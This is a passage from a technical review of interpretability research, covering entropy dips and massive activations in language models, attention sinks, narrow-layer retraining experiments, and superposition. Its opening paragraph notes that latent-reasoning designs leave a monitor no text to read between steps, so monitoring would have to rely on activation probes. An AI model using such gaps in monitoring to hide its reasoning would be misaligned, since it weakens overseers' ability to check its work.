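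Latent-reasoning designs remove the narrow point by sending activations, rather than a token, back to the first layer. Some feed the model's final vector in as the next input. Looped transformers run the same layers several times at one position, returning thousands of numbers to the first layer after each pass, so the chain of processing can grow without any new text. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) studies a related arrangement in which several models collaborate by exchanging attention caches instead of messages. With these designs, a monitor has no text to read between steps and would have to rely on probes and interventions on the activations.

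## The mid-depth compression in language models

The residual stream of a standard language model is equally wide at every depth, so it has no built-in bottleneck. Yet the matrix-based entropy of its activations, which is low when a few directions dominate, usually falls steeply after the early layers and recovers only near the output. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues described this dip and found that middle layers often give better embeddings (single vectors that each represent a whole text) than the last layer. They suggested that the middle layers act as an information bottleneck, discarding detail and keeping what matters, which would make their activations both compact and meaningful.

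The dip is easy to reproduce, but the bottleneck explanation for it has held up less well. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured 14 open models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, for a total of almost 20,000 combinations of model and prompt. In 99.97% of them, the entropy-based count of dimensions was lowest between the first and last layers. In Pythia-410M, the profile was nearly flat before training and the dip developed during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the dip.

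### One very large vector

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced the dip to the first token. At an early layer, a few numbers in that token's vector become thousands of times larger than typical values. These values, called massive activations, stay in the residual stream for most of the model's depth.

The entropy in question comes from a matrix with one row for each token of a single text. It therefore describes how the tokens of one text differ from each other, and doesn't compare different texts. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. Then the largest squared singular value satisfies

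$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

The proof is short. $\sigma_1^2$ is the most squared length that the tokens have in total along any one direction. It must be at least their total along the first token's direction, which is $M+\alpha R$. Since all the squared singular values add up to $M+R$, the top direction's share is at least $p = (M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$. The entropy is highest when the remaining directions share the rest equally, so for a matrix of rank $r$,

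$$S \le -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)+(1-p)\log_2(r-1).$$

Suppose the first vector in a 100-token text has length 100 and the others have length 1, each at right angles to the first. Then $M=10{,}000$, $R=99$ and $\alpha=0$, so $p$ is 0.990 and the bound on the entropy is about 0.14 bits. An even spectrum would have an entropy of 6.64 bits. The table gives the exact entropy for this text and some variations on it.

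| Length of first vector | The other 99 vectors, each of length 1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all at right angles to each other | 6.64 bits |
| 100 | all at right angles to each other | 0.14 bits |
| 100 | all identical | 0.08 bits |
| 1 | all identical | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000 | all at right angles to each other | 0.002 bits |

Only one of the 100 tokens changes between the first row and the second. In the fourth row, the other 99 have collapsed to a single point, yet the entropy is almost the same as in the second row. An entropy near zero can therefore mean either that all the tokens in a text have become alike or that one token is enormous.

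The size of the effect also depends on the length of the text. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 99% of the total squared length in a text of 100 tokens, but only half in a text of 10,000.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues recorded the activations of six models on 7,500 school-level maths problems. The length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at the layer where entropy collapsed. Averaged across models, the change in this length from one layer to the next correlated at −0.9 with the change in entropy. LLaMA3 8B was an extreme outlier because its first token's vector is very long at almost every layer, which leaves little change to correlate.

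In Pythia 410M, the bound was nearly equal to the measured entropy throughout the middle layers. This confirms the researchers' view that massive activations drive the compression. It also means that the entropy no longer visibly depends on the other tokens. For example, if the first of 100 vectors has length 1,000, the entropy is between 0.001 and 0.002 bits whether the other 99 are all different or all the same.

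The large vector at the first position can't summarize the text either, because in a left-to-right model that position receives no information from later ones. Many models begin every text with the same special token. In those models, the first position has the same activations for every text and carries zero bits about what follows, so the direction that dominates the middle layers is constant across texts.

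### Where the large vector comes from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how massive activations form in Llama and Qwen models.

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a particular direction $s$.
2. One or two early MLPs respond to that direction very strongly. For a few output units, the MLP computes roughly $\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the normalised input and $\lambda$ is very large.
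3. The skip connections carry the result through the middle layers, whose own contributions to those units are typically hundreds or thousands of times smaller.
4. Near the end, one or a few blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel it.

The identity of the first token hardly matters. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and newlines can also produce them later in the text, because early attention heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself.

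This account also fits where the dip occurs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the MLPs of layers 4 and 5 write the massive activations, and layers 27 and 28 remove them. Eliasof found the lowest dimension count in that model at a relative depth of 0.11, which is layer 4 of 28. The match is rough because that measurement covered only nine depths, but the compression starts earlier than "mid-depth" suggests.

Gemma 7B reaches the same result differently. All its token vectors start out large, and the early layers shrink every one except the first. The entropy depends on the size of the first token's vector relative to the others, not on the absolute size of the massive activation.

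### Attention sinks

The same token attracts a lot of attention. At each position, an attention head's weights over the current and earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when no token holds information useful to the head. In trained models, much of the weight then goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends mostly to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream at that position.

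Normalisation connects the sink to the massive activation. Before each attention block, the model divides every token's vector by its overall size. In the first token's vector, this leaves a few moderate numbers in the massive units and almost nothing elsewhere. The first token's key is therefore nearly the same in every text, which makes it easy for heads to attend to that token by default.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token at least 30% of its attention on average. The share of such heads rose to nearly 100% in the middle layers. This share had a correlation of 0.58 with the first token's length, which was weaker than the correlation between entropy and that length.

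The start-of-text token and the first position each contribute to this. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the start token of Llama-2-7B to the 16th position. The paper's sink score at that position rose from almost zero to 0.76, while the first position, which now held an ordinary token, still scored 0.92.

### Removing the massive activation

To test the cause directly, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, leaving other tokens' MLP outputs unchanged. The first token's length stayed within a factor of two of the others. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of sink heads fell from 85–100% to zero. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several steps, and the entropy dip disappeared only when the researchers removed all of them.

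The paper's text gives these entropies in bits, but its graphs label them as normalised, meaning a fraction of the maximum. An entropy of 0.5 bits would still be extreme compression, while half of the maximum, for a text of 1,000 tokens, is about 5 bits, or an effective count of 32 directions. The normalised reading fits the claim that the ablation removed the compression.

This is good evidence about what causes the dip. It can't show whether the model's performance depends on the dip, since entropy, attention and vector length don't measure performance.

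### The case that the compression is useful

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the dip is more than an artefact. They hold that massive activations divide processing into three phases, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, attention spreads widely and tokens gather context. From there to about 85% of the depth, the massive activation is present, sinks receive most of the attention, and tokens exchange much less information. In the last layers, the other tokens' vectors grow to lengths comparable to the first token's. Many heads then attend to the current token or the one before it, and the model works out its specific prediction.

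In this account, the middle phase preserves the tokens' individual content by reducing how much they mix. Attention averages vectors, and too much averaging would make all the tokens alike. A score for how widely attention spreads fell from 0.7–0.75 in the early layers to 0.3–0.4 once the massive activation appeared.

They also found that linear probes for answering ARC Easy science questions did best on layers 25 to 75% of the way through the model. Embeddings from those layers did best on 32 standard tasks too, beating those from early and late layers by 10 to 20%. When they used the logit lens to read answers from intermediate layers, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed flat until about halfway through and then rose. They conclude that classification benefits from a compact representation, while generating text needs the representation to expand again in later layers.

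This theory explains attention better than it explains compression. Attention sinks reduce mixing, and removing the massive activation in LLaMA3 8B removed the sinks. On compression, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues write that a few dominant directions preserve high-level context while discarding redundancies, but the most dominant direction belongs to a token that has no access to the context.

The embedding results peak within the compressed phase, but this adds little support. The phase covers about 65% of the layers, so a peak placed at random would fall inside it about two times in three.

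### Entropy without the first token

One check is to leave out the large vectors and recompute the entropy, which wouldn't change the model. Excluding only the first token may not be enough, because Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations point in almost the same direction. Even a single full stop with a massive activation could keep the entropy low.

The ablation in LLaMA3 8B comes closest to this check. Entropy no longer collapsed once the first token's vector had an ordinary size, which suggests that the other tokens' vectors were not collapsing on their own. But the ablation also removed the attention sinks, which changed what every later layer computed, so the other tokens' vectors differed from those in the intact model.

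Eliasof never isolates the first token, and the study's normalisation controls don't remove its effect. The main measure subtracts the average token vector before counting dimensions. This would remove a constant shared by all tokens, but in the example with 100 tokens it only reduces the squared length along the first token's direction from 10,000 to 9,900.

Another version also rescales each token to length 1 after subtracting the average, and the dip remained in 91% of cases. This doesn't control for one oversized token, because the rescaling comes after the subtraction. Suppose the first of 100 tokens has length 1,000 and the rest have length 1. The average contains a hundredth of the first token's vector, so subtracting it gives every other token a component of length 10 in the opposite direction. After rescaling, about 99% of each token's squared length lies along the first token's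 direction, and the entropy is low again. Rescaling before subtracting the average would have avoided this.

Other results in the same study suggest that detail survives the dip. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Eliasof replaced one answer option with another of the same token length, then copied the new option's vectors at the low-entropy stage into a run on the original prompt. The new option's average log-probability per token rose by 3.7 relative to the best original option, and it became the top choice in about 10% of cases. Copying unrelated options had almost no such effect. Inserting the vectors at other positions produced most of the same gain, so the model may partly have been repeating text encoded in the vectors. Either way, the vectors still specified a particular answer.

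The dip also stayed at the same layer when Eliasof asked the models to inspect the options instead of choosing one, and when he swapped an answer for an irrelevant one. A constant vector at the first position would not respond to such changes, though a bottleneck that selected task-relevant information might be expected to.

### Models with little or no massive activation

If the dip comes from massive activations, models without them should not show the dip unless their other tokens also compress. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the normalisation.

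| Normalisation | Perplexity | Attention-sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| the same, but on the input side only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| a bounded curve applied to each number separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Massive activations shrank by a factor of 7 to 40, while perplexity stayed the same or improved slightly, so language modelling at this scale doesn't require them. A model trained with them may still come to depend on them. Sinks remained in all four models, so sinks don't require massive activations either. The table suggests that the dip is much shallower in the last three models but can't establish its depth, because the bound depends on the first token's total squared length relative to that of the other tokens.

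The gated attention in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) goes further. It multiplies each attention head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, so a head can switch off without a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that this reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Massive activations grew gradually with depth instead of appearing abruptly at the sixth layer. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, gates that depended on the current activations practically eliminated both sinks and massive activations, with little effect on perplexity. Gates that depended only on a token's position or identity left strong sinks in place.

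Kim and colleagues also found a higher effective rank after the gate than before it in a gated model with about a billion parameters. They measured the output of the attention blocks rather than the residual stream, so the result doesn't settle the question about the dip. They also compared two points within one model, which can't show how a gated model's stream differs from an ungated model's. A gated model with a clear dip in its stream would be the best evidence yet for compression of some other kind.

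The evidence on learned sink terms is clearer. In OpenAI's GPT OSS models, each attention head has a learned number that absorbs unwanted attention, so the head doesn't need a real token for that purpose. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations, sinks on the first token and low entropy in these models. They tentatively suggest that the first token may still serve to add a constant to the residual stream, which the learned term can't do because it has no value vector. The sinks alternated from layer to layer, probably because every other layer attends only to nearby tokens.

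Many newer models replace most of their full-attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that massive activations in these models still concentrate on the first token and the first full stop. When full-attention layers are rare, the massive activations appear as isolated spikes just before each one, and the spikes merge into a plateau as full attention becomes more frequent. If the explanation is right, entropy in a model with few full-attention layers should drop briefly before each one and not stay low through the whole middle.

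### Are the compressed layers the most meaningful?

The bottleneck interpretation also requires the low-entropy layers to represent meaning well. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found nearly the opposite. They gave models sets of three sentences. In one set, the first sentence describes people near a table with open pizza boxes, the second paraphrases it, and the third repeats the first except that the boxes are closed.

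A layer passes if its embeddings place the two paraphrases closer to each other than either is to the lookalike. With averaged token vectors, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers, and models separated paraphrases from lookalikes more reliably only in later layers. Linear probes for the identity of the current token also performed worst around mid-depth, so the middle layers hadn't lost information about wording in exchange for information about meaning. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped, but those for clustering and reranking didn't. The weak region, at about 40 to 60% of the depth, coincided with the entropy minimum and the start of the recovery.

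This conflicts with the earlier embedding results, but perhaps less than it seems. A peak at 30% or 70% of the depth would fall within Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' range of 25 to 75% and still leave a valley at the centre. The two groups also tested different models and tasks. However, Rizwan and colleagues found the best scores mostly in the last few layers, which is harder to reconcile with an advantage for compressed layers.

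The massive activation may have caused some of the valley by distorting the embeddings. Rizwan and colleagues define the averaged embedding as the mean over all tokens, including the first. In the 100-token example, the first token contributes a vector of length 1 to the average, while the other 99 together contribute one of length 0.1. Two texts with the same first vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even if their content were completely unrelated.

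The distortion would also make texts with similar wording seem closer than texts with similar meaning. Scaling an embedding to length 1 normally removes the effect of how many tokens it averages. When the first token's constant vector dominates the average, the scaling mostly divides by that vector's length, and the distance between two texts depends on the sums of their other tokens. A paraphrase that adds several words then ends up further from the original than a sentence that swaps "open" for "closed". Averaging without the first token would show how much this matters.

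A drop in entropy can't explain every case in which meaning is harder to read at intermediate depths. In two Gemma models, probes that read single words to determine their sense also did worse at those depths. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip in an embedding model modified to use full attention, even though its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth.

### Making the middle layers physically narrow

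If middle layers need fewer dimensions, it should be possible to build them narrower. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) tried several shapes with the same number of parameters. Models wide at both ends and narrow in between did best. In their standard design, the narrowest layer comes three quarters of the way through and has 30% of the usual width, which is 480 dimensions instead of 1,600 in the 2-billion-parameter model. The saved parameters go to wider layers at the ends.

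| Parameters | Loss, constant width | Loss, narrow middle | Change in training compute | Change in average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 | −3.2% | −10.0% |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 | −3.7% | −11.0% |
| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 | −2.6% | −10.5% |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 | −2.5% | −10.9% |
| 3 billion (mixture of experts, 1 billion active) | 2.726 | 2.710 | −4.6% | −10.9% |

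The savings are larger when the models are compared at equal loss. From curves fitted to these results, Wu and colleagues calculate that a narrow-middle model could match the loss of the 2-billion-parameter baseline with 22% less training compute and a 15% smaller attention cache. They warn that current software and hardware favour layers of equal width, so the practical savings would be smaller until someone writes code for layers of unequal width.

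The baseline's entropy showed the familiar dip, falling close to zero in the middle layers. The narrow-middle model's entropy fell in the early layers but then stayed well above the baseline's. Good language modelling therefore doesn't require low entropy in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the narrower layers push the network to use its dimensions more evenly. A smaller massive activation would also raise the entropy, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the entropy curve.

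Information can bypass the narrow layers, so they, like the entropy dip, only resemble a bottleneck. Each block reads and writes only part of a wide stream, and the rest bypasses it until a later, wider block reads it. Wu and colleagues measured entropy on the whole stream, including the values that bypass the block.

One of their control experiments, at 500 million parameters, does contain a real cut. They discarded the unused numbers and filled the gaps with zeros when the stream widened again, so everything had to pass through the narrow part. At the best setting they tried, the loss was 3.124, worse than the 3.099 with the bypass but better than the 3.138 of the constant-width model. When a learned layer reconstructed the missing numbers instead, the loss was 3.150. A language model can pass everything through a narrower middle with little or no increase in loss, at least when it has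 wider layers at either end to compensate.

### What is left of the bottleneck reading

These experiments are better evidence for a built-in bottleneck than for a learned one. Wu and colleagues trained their models with the restriction in place, so training favoured early layers that packed the necessary information into fewer dimensions. In an ordinary model, low entropy is not evidence that the early layers do this. The cut is the stream at all positions together, and one constant vector at the first position does not narrow the stream at the others. Nor does it drown out the other tokens, because normalisation rescales each position separately before a block reads it.

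The idea that tokens exchange less information in the middle layers is more promising. If most heads are switched off at most positions, less information moves through attention in those layers, whatever the residual stream at each position contains. Sink counts are only indirect evidence of this, because a head that gives 90% of its attention to the sink can still carry information from one decisive word through the other 10%. A researcher could test the idea more directly by blocking attention to all tokens except the sink, one layer at a time, and seeing which tasks fail.

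Whether ordinary tokens also compress is still an open question, but testing it takes little compute. The test is to exclude every token with a massive activation, recompute the entropy at each layer, and compare the result with an untrained copy of the model. The evidence for the J-space, which Anthropic located in a band of middle layers, doesn't depend on the outcome because it comes from interventions on word-linked directions, not from entropy.

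## Narrowing a layer on purpose and seeing what survives

Wu and colleagues' narrow-middle language models lost little performance because they trained with the restriction and could adapt to it. Researchers can study this kind of adaptation by making a layer too narrow to carry everything the network would normally send through it, retraining the network, and examining what the layer then carries.

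Narrowing a layer and retraining the network shows which information training keeps when there isn't room for all of it, whereas ablation and patching show what an existing network relies on. Retraining avoids the unfamiliar activations that ablation can produce, but the results describe the new network, not the original.

Every path from input to output has to pass through the thin layer, or the network will learn to route information around it. The experiment also needs a full-width control and several runs at each width. If accuracy doesn't fall as the layer gets thinner, the layer still has spare capacity, and its contents reveal little about which information the network keeps when it can't keep everything.

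A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. When a layer has too few units to represent each feature separately, training can drop a feature. It can also merge the feature with similar ones, so that later layers can detect a curve but not which way it bends. Or it can pack several features into the same units, in a pattern that later layers can still separate.

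### A model of the optic nerve

The retina's output cells typically respond to contrast between a spot and its surroundings, while many cells in the brain's first visual area respond to edges at particular angles. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) tested whether the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve could explain the difference.

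The network classified greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Two convolutional layers represented the retina, and up to four more, followed by two fully connected layers, represented the brain. In the control, every convolutional layer had 32 channels. The narrowed versions reduced the retina's output to 4, 2 or 1 channels. The layers formed a plain chain, so this output was a cut that all information about the image had to pass through. Accuracy rose with both the width of the cut and the depth of the brain layers, so both were limiting the network.

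What each channel responded to was found by computing how its activation would change with each pixel of a blank image. In the control, the retina's output mostly detected edges. When that output was narrowed to 4, 2 or 1 channels, it had centre-surround filters, which compare a spot with its surroundings, and edge filters appeared one layer later, as they do in mammals. The edge filters took input mostly from centre-surround units lined up along the edge.

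In further experiments with two thin layers in a row, both had centre-surround filters, and edge filters appeared only in the first wide layer after them. The change to edges therefore seems to come from the widening, not from a fixed depth. In another version, every retinal unit had its own weights, which limited the number of units but not the number of different filters. Centre-surround filters still emerged, in one group for light spots and another for dark ones. When Lindsey and colleagues tried noisy images and a penalty on activity instead of a thin layer, the filters stayed edge-like.

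A greyscale CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and one channel at full resolution also has 1,024 activations, so even the thinnest retina could pass on a copy of the whole image. It was a bottleneck only relative to the layers on either side, which had 32,768 activations each. The centre-surround filters therefore show which format training produces when a wide layer has to build on a thin one, but not what a network discards when the image won't fit.

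### What lies behind the thin layer matters

The same thin layer carried different information depending on the depth of the network behind it. With a deep "brain", the retina was close to linear. At a width of one channel, a linear model of the pixels explained about 90% of the variance in its output. A linear decoder could also reconstruct the image well from that output. With a shallow "brain", the retina's output was less linear and less useful for reconstructing the image, but it separated the ten classes better. With no convolutional layer behind the retina, its filters varied between runs and were hard to interpret.

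Lindsey and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. In a shallow network, the retina has to start extracting useful features because few layers follow it, whereas in a deep network later layers can do that and the retina does best to pass on as much information as possible. The near-linear retina still helped. When the researchers replaced it with its best linear approximation and retrained the rest of the network, the next layer separated the classes much better than the first layer of a network trained directly on the images.

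Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, found a similar effect in small classifiers with two to five layers, all trained on the same data. A linear decoder identified the class better from the first layer of the shallow networks, while a nearest-neighbour decoder did better on the first layer of the deep ones. The first layer of the shallow networks also had a higher participation ratio. So a low dimension count doesn't mean that a layer passes on less of the image. This is probably because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, which concentrates the variance of natural images in a few directions, and faithful copies of the images keep that concentration.

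The training images also shape what gets through. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* repeated the retina experiment in colour. As the layer got thinner, more of its channels became colour-opponent, meaning they were excited by some hues and inhibited by others, most often red against green. At a width of one, nearly all of them did, though this is based on only ten networks per setting, with one such channel each. Randomly shuffling the images' colour channels removed colour opponency but left the spatial filters. When the "brain" got one layer deeper, the pattern moved one layer later, so its position depended more on the distance from the output than from the input.

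The information that survives in a narrowed layer therefore depends on the task, the data, and how much processing the later layers can do. A researcher who reports what survived should repeat the experiment with both a deeper and a shallower network after the narrowed layer.

### When packing pays

Packing has its own name, superposition, and its own theory. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to send $n$ features through $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild them:

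$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each feature $x_i$ is active with probability $p$, in which case its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is zero. The loss is $\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

Two features and one number are enough to show how packing works. The network can drop the second feature, with $W=(1,0)$, or pack both, with $W=(1,-1)$. In the packed version, $h = x_1-x_2$, and the ReLUs assign a positive value to the first feature and a negative value to the second. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the output is (0.8, 0), which is correct. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then $h=0.3$ and the output is (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both features, a kind of error called interference.

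Packing causes errors only when both features are active, whereas dropping a feature causes errors throughout. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance $I$, at most 1. With $b=0$ for packing and the best constant guess for a dropped feature, the average losses are

$$\text{packing: } \frac{p^2(1+I)}{6},\qquad \text{dropping: } I\left(\frac p3-\frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

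Packing two features together is better when $p < 4I/(2+5I)$, where $p$ is the fraction of the time each feature is active and $I$ is the second feature's importance relative to the first. Two equally important features are worth packing if each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%. Rare features are therefore the best candidates for packing, and the layer drops unimportant ones first.

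The trained networks behaved in the same way, switching sharply from one solution to another as the features became rarer or more important. Without the ReLU on the output, the best a network could do was keep the $m$ most important features and drop the rest, however rare the features were.

The theory also predicts that a network will merge two features that always occur together if it has room for only one, storing their sum and discarding their difference. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store three such pairs in two numbers. When the features were rare, all six had separate directions, spaced around a circle. As the features were made more common, each pair gradually merged into one direction. The merging of similar features in a narrowed layer is therefore not evidence against superposition. A network that merged or dropped features in conditions where superposition should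 help would count against the theory.

### The layer cut from 480 neurons to 10

The idea of superposition drew heavily on InceptionV1, where researchers had found single neurons that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, one of those researchers, now rejects that reading. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay he describes as a working hypothesis, he argues that when a network runs short of neurons, each neuron covers a broader concept rather than several unrelated features. In his account, a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger network splits it into several neurons for specific cars.

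The most direct test is to narrow a layer and retrain the network. The figures here come from a Chinese press account, 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Cammarata chose layer 3b of InceptionV1 because no residual stream lets signals bypass it, cut it from 480 neurons to 10, and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were reportedly readable. One, for "curves and rings", replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered round shapes.

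It can't be right to describe all 480 neurons as curve detectors, since 480 is the width of the whole layer. Gorton (2024) notes in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* that the layer's curve detectors are concentrated in one branch. The network therefore had to fit many other kinds of feature into the same ten neurons.

Ten neurons can also carry more information than the number suggests. Layer 3b of the standard network computes each neuron at 28 × 28 positions across the image, so ten neurons still give 7,840 activations, while naming one of a thousand classes takes only 10 bits. A later layer can also combine responses from different positions. If a general curve neuron responds at several neighbouring points, their arrangement shows which way the curve bends, even though no single response does. Features that merge at one position can therefore stay distinct across the whole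 layer.

Cammarata's theory predicts readable neurons, but the superposition theory predicts some of the same results. Detectors for neighbouring angles respond to many of the same curves, so they are correlated and good candidates for merging. A classifier, unlike the toy networks, also doesn't have to rebuild its features, so merging the angles doesn't make its classifications worse if no class depends on a curve's exact angle.

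### Was it scarcity or architecture?

InceptionV1's last layer was the other main evidence for superposition, because almost none of its neurons seemed to have a clear meaning. Cammarata attributes this to architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made those layers look harder to interpret than they were. He trained versions with newer architectures, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. The networks stayed mostly interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes.

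If a shortage of neurons were enough to make the layer unreadable, a better architecture of the same size shouldn't have helped so much. Better tools alone don't explain the change either, because the deep layers were still messy when he retrained the original design. A supporter of superposition could reply that the improvements relieved the shortage by letting the network use its neurons more efficiently. The size range is harder for them to explain, since the smallest networks should have been the most crowded.

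People have a lot of leeway in judging a neuron "interpretable". Cammarata holds that neurons grow by what he calls recursive generalization. In his example, a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Tracking a neuron through training can support such an account. Without that evidence, someone could find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so a description should have to predict new inputs that activate the neuron.

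Gorton had found signs of packing in layer 3b at its full width. One of its neurons responds to curves at two very different angles. A sparse autoencoder divided that neuron's activity mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature, which shrank as the penalty on activity increased. The autoencoder also found detectors for angles that no single neuron covered. These selected examples show that the angles are separable in the layer's activations, but not that later layers separate them. Cammarata raises the same objection to another famous case, in which a car feature seemed to spread across dog neurons. He found nothing downstream that used the combination.

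### Replies to the essay

The essay drew strong objections. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises some that *MIT Technology Review* collected. According to that summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. That question is central here because packed information is stored in those combinations.

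Cammarata's company, Goodfire, followed in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons had one main function, though some were polysemantic, meaning they had several unrelated functions.

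inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the sparsity result on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models. In Goodfire's own model, the share kept was about 18% once the study counted the neurons that are always on.

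These results make it harder to trace a whole computation by hand, but they don't distinguish between merging and packing. Merged neurons can fire rarely, and packing works best when features are rare, so sparse activity is consistent with both. None of the 23 models had a layer narrowed on purpose.

A neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs without serving unrelated functions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the word "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

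Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. She expects superposition-type compression in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs it far more because many layers of neurons share its few dimensions. Compressing everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression saves. She also cites a method that breaks an MLP into the parts it uses and finds fewer parts than neurons.

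If she is right, a model can have both readable neurons and a densely packed stream, but it would still be hard to trace how the neurons affect each other. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even perfectly identified features have to act on each other through the low-dimensional stream, which can create large apparent connections between features that never interact in practice. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so we can't assume that findings about its neurons hold for neurons in a transformer.

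### An experiment to separate merging from packing

Examining neurons one at a time can't settle the question. Suppose a narrowed layer has two neurons and has to handle three features.

| Feature present | Packed code (neurons 1 and 2) | Merged code (neurons 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| left-bending curve | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| fur | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| right-bending curve | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In both networks, neuron 1 responds to curves in general and looks readable. Only the packed network can still tell the two curves apart, with the help of neuron 2, which responds to fur and right-bending curves. Someone might label neuron 2 a detector for some texture that fur and those curves share.

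A decisive experiment needs a task in which the distinction matters. Researchers could add small synthetic marks to the training images and make the correct answer depend on which mark is present, choosing how many kinds of mark to use, how often each appears and which ones appear together. They would then retrain the network with fewer neurons in the thin layer than kinds of mark. The layer should have only one position, so that the network can't store the differences in a spatial arrangement.

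Because the layer is a cut, we can tell what got through from the network's answers alone. If the network still identifies every mark, the layer has preserved every distinction. If the layer has merged two marks, the network will confuse them even when each appears alone. If the layer has packed the marks, the network should instead make mistakes when several appear at once. In the table, a left-bending curve together with fur gives the pattern 1, 1, which the packed network would take for a right-bending curve.

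A single neuron could give each mark its own activation level, but adding a little noise to the layer during training would discourage this. The researchers could then train a series of networks, each on data where the marks are more common. If superposition explains the result, the networks should switch from packing the marks to dropping or merging them as interference becomes more frequent. If networks never pack, they should lose some marks at every frequency, including those where the toy model favours packing.

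### Bottlenecks designed to be read

Designers can decide what a thin layer will mean before training, rather than working it out afterwards, as in the concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One part of the network scores named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour or bill shape, and a second part predicts the species from those scores alone.

The weakness is that a score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and its digits can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose the only concept is "round", and the network gives these scores to the four pictures from earlier.

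| Picture | Score for "round" | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | 0.97 | 1 |
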